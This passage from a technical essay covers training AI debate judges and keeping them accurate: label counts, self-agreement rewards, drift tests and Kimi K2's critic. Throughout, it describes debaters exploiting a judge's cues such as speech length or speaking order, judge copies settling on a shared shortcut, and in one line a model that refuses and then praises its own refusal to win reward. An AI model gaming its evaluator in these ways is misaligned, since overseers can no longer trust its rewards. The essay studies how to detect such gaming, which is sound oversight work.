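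The reader asked how to train an arguer that is myopic in the stricter sense. Hubinger conceded that ordinary myopic training wouldn't guarantee one. He suggested more oversight and tools for inspecting the model, but said it was unknown whether they would work. The reader still guessed that training would not converge to the truth, even with unlimited data, and contrasted it with debate, where both players compete in a zero-sum game with a known solution. The reader talked about writing code to test the coin example, but neither reported experimental results for it.

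Hubinger and the reader also disagreed about arguments that cite the forecaster's own predictions. To add up a long list of numbers, for example, the arguer could cite the forecaster's totals for the two halves, leaving the person to check one addition. The reader pointed out that such arguments can be circular. The arguer could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the forecaster's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that claim by citing 8 − 5 = 2, though both are wrong. The list avoids this problem because the halves keep getting shorter until the person can see each number directly. Hubinger thought that in theory the person could insist on smaller and smaller claims for any question a computer can answer, but the reader doubted that people could do this in practice.

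### A version without the person

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making using only language models, without a human. The same model played both the forecaster and the arguer. It made an initial judgment, wrote an argument meant to shift that judgment as far as possible, then judged again. The process stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. They describe only prompting the models, not updating their weights, so this did not test the training Hubinger proposed.

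They used the benchmarks' answer keys to compare the accuracy of the first and final judgments. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each family of models.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples (moral dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
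| Llama 3 (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The later judgments were more accurate on average, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Most of the Llama models' average gain on TruthfulQA came from the largest one, which improved by 17 points. Comparing the first and last judgments also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering again.

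Gho and colleagues conclude that market making turns truth-seeking into an equilibrium. However, their stopping rule requires only that the model's probabilities stay close together, so three outputs of 0.7 in a row count as equilibrium whatever the correct answer is. Probabilities of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.60 also count, although the first and last favor opposite answers. They assumed that both roles participated in good faith and did not test the method against deceptive arguments.

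Still, a developer needs their comparison before using later verdicts as training targets. Training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict its later verdicts could have improved its first answers on the justice questions. The same training would have made gpt-oss-120b's first answers slightly worse on most of the benchmarks. A developer can tell the two cases apart by checking the verdicts against the answer keys.

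### When deferring to a later belief makes sense

Philosophers have debated the same rule for people. Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle of reflection in *Belief and the Will* (1984). It says that a person who supposes that tomorrow she will give a claim a probability of r should give it a probability of r on that supposition today:

```
P_today(claim | P_tomorrow(claim) = r) = r
```

Her probability today should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The three-turn training enforces this condition.

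Van Fraassen supported reflection with a betting argument. Suppose Carol gives a claim a probability of 0.5 today but is certain that she will give it 0.8 tomorrow. Today she is willing to sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Tomorrow she will be willing to buy it back for 80 cents, losing 30 cents whether the claim is true or false. Reflection is therefore a condition of coherence between beliefs at different times. Because the loss is the same either way, avoiding it gives Carol no information about whether the claim is true.

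Deference also makes no sense when the later belief will be worse. In 1991, David Christensen gave the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it should not conclude today that she will probably be able to fly. In William Talbott's example from the same year, a person who has just eaten spaghetti knows that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate, but that is no reason to doubt it now. R. A. Briggs argued in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that the principle holds for people who are certain that they will learn only truths and will update on them correctly.

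A developer can't assume that a judge's later verdict is more accurate just because the judge has read more of the debate. A persuasive but false speech can mislead the judge, and a judge reading a very long transcript may lose track of an early argument that settled the matter. Debaters are also trained specifically to change the judge's later verdict.

A later verdict is better informed when it depends on something the earlier one could not use, such as a quotation the judge can check against the source or time to carry out a calculation. A model asked for 17 × 24 might guess 398 at first and get 408 after working it out. Training the first answer to match the second would teach it something true. Zhou's judge, which had to solve each problem before accepting an answer, improved for much the same reason. The method transfers ability from slow judgments to fast ones. If a judge is right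 70% of the time after the opening speeches and 90% after the whole debate, learning to predict its final verdicts perfectly would raise its early accuracy to 90% and leave its final accuracy unchanged.

Later verdicts also add only noise beyond a certain point. *Learning to Predict Independent of Span* gives the example of predicting the number of heads in three coin tosses, which has an expected value of 1.5 before the first toss. Once a forecast equals the expected result, later targets can be more specific or noisier, but no more informative for that forecast. Likewise, if a judge has already weighed the evidence correctly after the second turn, training it to match its verdict after a third speech won't improve the earlier verdict.

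### Image networks that predict their own outputs

The best reply to these objections comes from computer vision. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), Grill, Strub and colleagues trained an image network, BYOL, without labels. They made two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours. The network saw one version and had to predict the output that a slowly updated copy of itself produced for the other. Giving the same output for every image would have made the predictions perfect but the outputs useless. BYOL avoided this and learned features from which a simple classifier identified 74.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

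Chen and He simplified the method in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020). Their network, SimSiam, predicts its own current output for the other version of the image, rather than the output of a slow copy. It keeps two other parts of BYOL. A small additional network, the predictor, processes only one of the two outputs, and a *stop-gradient* prevents training from adjusting the output used as the target. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy after a short training run. Without the stop-gradient, it soon made perfect predictions, but its accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Accuracy also fell to 0.1% when the predictor was removed.

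A version with only two adjustable numbers, w and p, shows how these parts can prevent collapse. It resembles the linear networks that Tian, Chen and Ganguli analysed in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021), and leaves out the rescaling of outputs that BYOL and SimSiam use. The network multiplies its input by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The two inputs share a signal with variance 1, and each has independent noise with variance 0.25. Training takes small steps to reduce the loss, which is half the average squared error.

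| Version | Rate of change of w | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient and predictor | −pw(1.25p − 1) | w stops changing when p reaches 0.8 |
| Stop-gradient, no predictor | −0.25w | w shrinks to 0 |
| Predictor, no stop-gradient | −w(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25) | w shrinks to 0 |

The constant solution is an output of zero for every image. Without the stop-gradient, training can reduce the error by shrinking the target, so w always falls. With both the stop-gradient and the predictor, the predictor can account for the noise by scaling its prediction down to 0.8 times the network's output, and training then stops changing w. If w starts at 1 and p at 0.5, w settles at about 1.18. Some starting values, such as w = 0.2 and p = 1.2, still lead to the constant solution, but ordinary ones don't.

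If w starts at −1 instead of 1, it settles at −1.18. The network keeps just as much information about the image, but every output is reversed. The reversal doesn't matter in computer vision, because researchers measure accuracy by training a classifier on the outputs with labelled photographs, and the classifier learns how the outputs correspond to the labels. BYOL's 74.3% therefore depends on the ImageNet labels, even though the network was trained without them. People also supplied information when they chose how to alter the photographs. Changing the colours trains the network to give colour little weight, which helps it recognise dogs but would be a poor choice for telling ripe fruit from unripe.

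Grill, Strub and colleagues also trained a network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed, random weights. Classifying images from the random network's features gave 1.4% accuracy, while using the trained network's features gave 18.8%. A network can evidently learn something useful about images by predicting a meaningless target. A debate judge might likewise learn to represent arguments better by predicting its later outputs, and a developer could then use a few outside labels to train a classifier that gives verdicts from those representations.

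Using the predictions directly as verdicts is much riskier. A stop-gradient could keep the judge from settling on 0.5 for every debate, but its verdicts could still depend on the wrong feature. Self-prediction favours features that stay the same throughout a debate, and a debater's confident tone may persist more reliably than the strength of the argument. There would also be no classifier trained on labels to correct a reversed verdict before it was used to reward the debaters.

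## How many outside labels a judge needs and how to detect drift

A handful of outside labels is enough to detect a reversed judge. Choosing between judges of similar accuracy takes more labels, and keeping a judge accurate while debaters train against it takes a steady supply of them. The calculations below use the three example judges from earlier. The published evidence, none of which involved debate, comes from a theorem about students who grade essays, tests of commercial judges that changed without notice, and a chat model that acted as its own critic.

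### Choosing between fixed judges

Suppose a developer has K verdict rules to choose from, and the best one is more accurate than each of the others by at least δ. The developer draws n debates at random, obtains the correct verdict for each, and keeps the rule that gets the most right. The chance of keeping the wrong rule is at most η if

```
n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln(2K/η)
```

The developer can choose wrongly only if some rule's accuracy on the sample differs from its true accuracy by at least δ/2. For each rule, the probability of this is at most 2e^(−nδ²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that a random sample's average is far from the true average. The probability that it happens for at least one of K rules is at most K times that, and setting this bound equal to η gives the formula.

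The sound-argument judge is right in 90% of debates. Its nearest rival, the last-speaker judge, is right in 50%, so δ is 0.4. The table gives the number of labels needed for a 5% chance of error.

| Lead of the best rule | Labels for 3 rules | Labels for 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 60 | 133 |
| 10 points | 958 | 2,120 |
| 5 points | 3,830 | 8,478 |

Adding rules only slightly increases the number of labels needed, because K is inside a logarithm, but halving the lead quadruples it. The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any set of rules. With the three example judges, ten labels would pick out the sound-argument judge about 97% of the time.

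The developer must settle the rules before looking at the labels. A judge trained on 60 labels can memorise them, so measuring its accuracy takes another 60 that it has never seen. The labelled debates must also resemble the ones the judge will later rule on, but debate training makes them differ.

### Why old labels stop working

The length-sensitive judge from earlier was right in 82% of debates before the debaters learned to write longer speeches, and in 58% afterwards. Suppose the alternative judge ignores length but misreads more arguments, and is right 75% of the time throughout. The length-sensitive judge leads by 7 points on the early debates, and 1,789 labels are enough to choose it with 95% confidence. Once the debaters adapt, it trails by 17 points. Labelling more of the early debates would only increase the developer's confidence in the judge that later does worse.

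*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. A fixed reward model gives training a stable objective, but the outputs it scores change along with the model being trained. Labels for a judge therefore have to come from current debates.

The developer therefore has to collect new labels at each checkpoint. To choose among three rules at each of 20 checkpoints, with a 5% chance of any error over the whole run, the developer replaces η with η/20. That raises the requirement from 60 labels to 98 per checkpoint, or 1,960 in all. The older labels are still correct and useful for replay, but they no longer measure how well the judge handles what the debaters do now.

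### Mixing labels with self-agreement

A developer with few labels might supplement them with a reward for agreement. Let λ be the share of debates with outside labels. On those debates, the judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. On the rest, its reward is the corrected agreement score, which is 0.32 for the sound-argument judge and 0.50 for the last-speaker judge.

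```
sound-argument judge:  0.9λ + 0.32(1 − λ)
last-speaker judge:    0.5λ + 0.50(1 − λ)
```

The sound-argument judge earns more only if 0.4λ > 0.18(1 − λ), so λ must exceed 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31. With 10,000 debates, the developer would need more than 3,100 labels. Leaving out the correction doesn't lower this threshold, because the uncorrected scores of 0.82 and 1.00 also differ by 0.18.

If the judge instead gets a fixed reward for every unlabelled debate, that reward is the same for both judges and cancels out, so the sound-argument judge gets more reward for any λ above zero. A constant reward doesn't change how a model behaves, so this amounts to leaving the unlabelled debates out of the judge's training.

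The threshold of 0.31 comes from comparing two judges whose copies all follow the same rule. Labels need more weight if the copies have already settled on the last speaker, because a copy that starts to weigh the arguments loses all its agreement reward. It gains from the change only if 0.9λ exceeds 0.5, so λ must be above 0.56. Both thresholds depend on how well the judge reads arguments.

| Accuracy when following the arguments | Label share at which sound judging earns more | Label share that breaks an established last-speaker convention |
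|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 51% |
| 90% | 31% | 56% |
| 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 60% | 83% | 83% |

When the judge finds debates hard, the developer would have to label most of them to outweigh the harm from the agreement reward. Labeling fewer still helps somewhat if the judge mostly follows the arguments at the start of training. With labels on a fifth of the debates, a judge with 90% accuracy can rely on the last-speaker cue in up to 51% of its verdicts before training increases that reliance, compared with 39% without labels.

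### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

Gao and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for peer grading. Students can again read an essay carefully or grade it on a feature they all see at a glance. In the simplest case, that feature is unrelated to the essay's quality. With probability p, the instructor checks a student's grade against one from a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, whose grades may be noisy but are unbiased. Otherwise, the student gets either a flat payment or one set by a peer-prediction method.

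If unchecked grades earn a flat payment, each student's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. A student does better by reading carefully if the share of grades checked, p, times the extra reward for careful reading in a check exceeds the cost of the effort. If the extra reward is 0.4, as for the sound-argument judge, and the effort costs 0.02, the instructor has to check 5% of the grades. If unchecked grades earn Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment instead, glancing earns 0.18 more than careful reading on each of them. The instructor then has to check at least 34% before students do better by all grading honestly than by all glancing.

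Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction never lowers the required share of checks under one condition. The condition is that, with no checks, glancing is an equilibrium that pays every student at least as well as honesty, even if careful reading takes no effort. They show that this holds for every peer-prediction method they know of that doesn't require advance knowledge of the statistics of what graders observe. Flat payments also give a stronger guarantee, because they make honesty the best choice whatever other students do. In the comparison, peer prediction only has to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

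The proof assumes that each student uses one strategy for all essays, that the instructor picks essays to check without looking at the grades, and that the total amount paid out doesn't matter. The free feature takes each value equally often, much as each side of a debate speaks last half the time. If honest reading already earned more than the cue, as it could when one side nearly always speaks last, the condition would fail and peer prediction might reduce the number of checks needed. Gao and colleagues also suggest that checks might work better if they depended on the reports. For a judge, that could mean labelling more debates after a long run of verdicts for the last speaker.

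Later research is more favorable to peer prediction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, found that existing ways of comparing it with spot-checking can give contradictory results, and proposed a common measure that expresses a peer-prediction method's value in terms of spot checks. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a small Mistral model helped score the answers of three Llama models by peer prediction. Larger models got higher scores across 85 subject areas, and the scores rose with accuracy. But this test scored separately built models that answer questions, and copies of one judge that train on their agreement have far more opportunity to develop a shared convention.

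### Comparing reward with accuracy

To detect drift, the developer should set aside some labelled debates before training starts and never train the judge or the debaters on them. At each checkpoint, the judge rules on these debates and on a freshly labelled sample of current ones. The developer then plots the judge's accuracy on both sets beside its training reward. If the reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, this is the pattern that Zhou measured as the judge–truth gap.

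The samples must be large enough to show a change. With 200 labels, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a drop to 85% would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

Some warning signs can be checked without labels. If the developer assigns the speaking order at random, a judge that ignores the order should rule for the last speaker about half the time. Over 400 debates, that share should fall between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so a share of 60% would be strong evidence that the judge favours the last speaker. The developer can also test whether the judge reads the question by changing it so that the other answer becomes correct. If a judge picks Bali as the warmer of two destinations and still picks it when asked for the colder one, it is probably ignoring the question.

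Detecting a judge's bias toward longer speeches requires outside labels, because the honest side may have good reasons to write more. The developer can use the labels to compare the judge's accuracy when the correct side wrote the longer speech with its accuracy in the other debates. A judge that is right 95% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second is relying on length, even if its average accuracy looks acceptable.

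Any debate that fools the judge belongs in a permanent collection of test cases. *Reward Engine* (2026) applies this idea to rewards for agents that use software tools. It tests a reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the repaired reward also passes the accumulated cases, and freezes the reward while an agent is using it. A co-trained judge can't stay frozen throughout training, but the developer can test every new version on the same collection.

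*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often to intervene. It added a separate language model as a reviewer to systems that invent and solve their own coding and mathematics tasks. Reviewing at a low to moderate rate gave nearly all the benefit, and the most useful feedback drew on whether the solutions had passed an automatic check. The reviewer was a model and advised solvers, so these results are only a rough guide to how often a developer should label debates.

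### A sequential test for judge drift

If someone checks the plot after every batch using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test will eventually go off by chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a test that remains valid however often someone checks it.

Li's problem comes from companies that use a strong model to score their product's outputs. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the supplier has changed the judge. Li keeps a fixed set of 200 items with human scores, which the paper calls an anchor set, and has the current judge re-score one of them, chosen at random, after every five product outputs. All scores run from 0 to 1. The test works like a gambler who bets that the judge has changed:

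```
gap    = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2
wealth = wealth × [1 + bet × (average gap at the start − gap)]
alarm when wealth ≥ 2 × number of criteria / allowed false-alarm rate
```

The wealth starts at 1. While the judge is unchanged, the average gap stays where it began, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The version shown here bets that the judge has become harsher, and another bets that it has become more lenient. Running both on each of five scoring criteria makes ten bets, so a threshold of 100 keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 10%.

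If the judge became harsher by 0.16 on one criterion, the gap would fall by 0.08. With a bet of 1 and no random variation, each re-scoring would multiply the wealth by 1.08, so the wealth would pass 100 after 60 re-scorings, or 300 product outputs.

Li tested the method on ratings of assistant responses and of summaries, in streams of 1,200 outputs where any change came after the first 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The test detected this change in all 60 runs on the assistant responses, after a median of 498 outputs, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. When nothing had changed, Li's test raised false alarms in 3% of the assistant-response streams, compared with 75% for a conventional test repeated on a moving window without correction.

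The test was much weaker with a smaller fixed set. With 50 items and one re-scoring for every 20 outputs, it caught the same replacement in only 7% of runs. Re-scoring the larger set cost about a fifth as much as having the strong judge score every output.

A stricter judge is harder to identify because it also makes the product look worse. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the alarm for the product sometimes went off first. Li therefore waits to see whether the test of the judge also goes off before attributing the change to the product. On assistant responses, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a wait of 50 outputs, and in 10 with a wait of 300. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt changed the scores more, the longer wait eliminated these errors.

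### What a fixed set misses

Li's method can distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product because the fixed items stay the same when the product changes. For the same reason, in debate training it misses judging errors that appear only in newer debates. The length-sensitive judge would have stayed 82% accurate on a fixed set of early debates however much the debaters adapted, so the test would have detected no change.

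The test also needs adjusting for a co-trained judge, which is supposed to change. Li's judges changed because someone replaced the model or rewrote its prompt. Betting in both directions would raise an alarm when a co-trained judge improved, so the developer can score each verdict as right or wrong and bet only on a fall in accuracy. Li adds that human labels can become outdated if standards change, and that pooling all subjects makes it harder to detect a judge that has changed on only one.

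Accuracy on the fixed set and on fresh debates together gives a better diagnosis than either alone.

| Fixed set | Fresh debates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No drift large enough to detect |
| Steady | Falling | Debaters have found a new cue, or the debates have become harder |
| Falling | Steady | The judge is forgetting how to handle old tactics |
| Falling | Falling | The judge has become worse in general |

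In the second case, the developer can show the fresh debates to people, or to a judge with much more time to reason. If they also struggle, the debates are probably harder, but if they find the debates easy, the debaters are probably exploiting the original judge.

### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a trillion-parameter model, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose training combined outside labels with the model's own verdicts. On mathematics, logic and programming tasks, the model earned rewards from automatic checks such as unit tests. On tasks like creative writing, it compared its own responses in pairs and ranked them against written criteria, some of which people wrote for particular kinds of request.

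The critic began with outside information, because K2 had already learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the critic on K2's latest answers to the checkable tasks, so its labels came from current outputs and didn't depend on its own opinion. Bai and colleagues expect that learning to judge checkable answers also improves the critic's judgment of answers that nobody can check.

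Their account of the critic doesn't test this expectation, since it gives neither the critic's accuracy on tasks without checkable answers nor a comparison with a critic that stopped learning after its initial training. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on blind votes by users. But that ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it doesn't show how much the critic's updates contributed.

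The criteria also show how a judge can favour a style that the checkable tasks don't correct. One criterion forbids opening with praise for the user, and another forbids explaining why the response is good. The second would penalise the trick Liu and colleagues saw, in which a model refused a request and then added that it approved of the refusal. However, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria also discourage hedging, so the critic may prefer confident answers even when a question deserves caution. In a debate, this preference would teach both sides to sound certain. A unit test can't correct the preference, because code passes or fails however confidently the model describes it.

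Other systems combine the two sources differently. In *SAGE* (2026), a critic scores the questions and plans that a model writes, but an external verifier decides whether the final answers are correct, so a mistaken critic can't mark a wrong answer as right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists the newer EvoRubrics, which trains a model together with the generator of the criteria used to score it. Two other systems alternate between training a generator of criteria and training a judge that applies them. The survey describes the reward in one medical system as still grounded in people, because medical records, conversations and written standards determine what the evaluator learns to reward. That grounding applies only to cases the records and standards cover, just as K2's unit tests apply only to code.

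### A checklist in order of use

1. Trace every training label to its source, and mark those that come from the judge, its copies or its later versions.
2. Set aside a fixed set of labelled debates, about 200 or more, and keep it out of all training.
3. Compare candidate judges on labelled debates. About 60 labels will rule out a reversed or last-speaker judge, but a 5-point difference takes thousands.
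4. Assign the speaking order at random and put a limit on speech length.
5. Train the judge on labelled debates and leave the others out, unless tests on fresh labels show that an agreement reward helps.
6. At every checkpoint, label a random sample of current debates, and plot accuracy on both sets beside the judge's reward.
7. Test whether verdicts follow speaking order or length, and whether they change when the question does.
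8. Run a sequential test for falling accuracy on the fixed set.
9. If reward and accuracy separate, pause the debaters, find the cue they are using, and add labelled examples of it to the judge's training data. Keep some for the permanent test collection, and run the whole collection again before training resumes.
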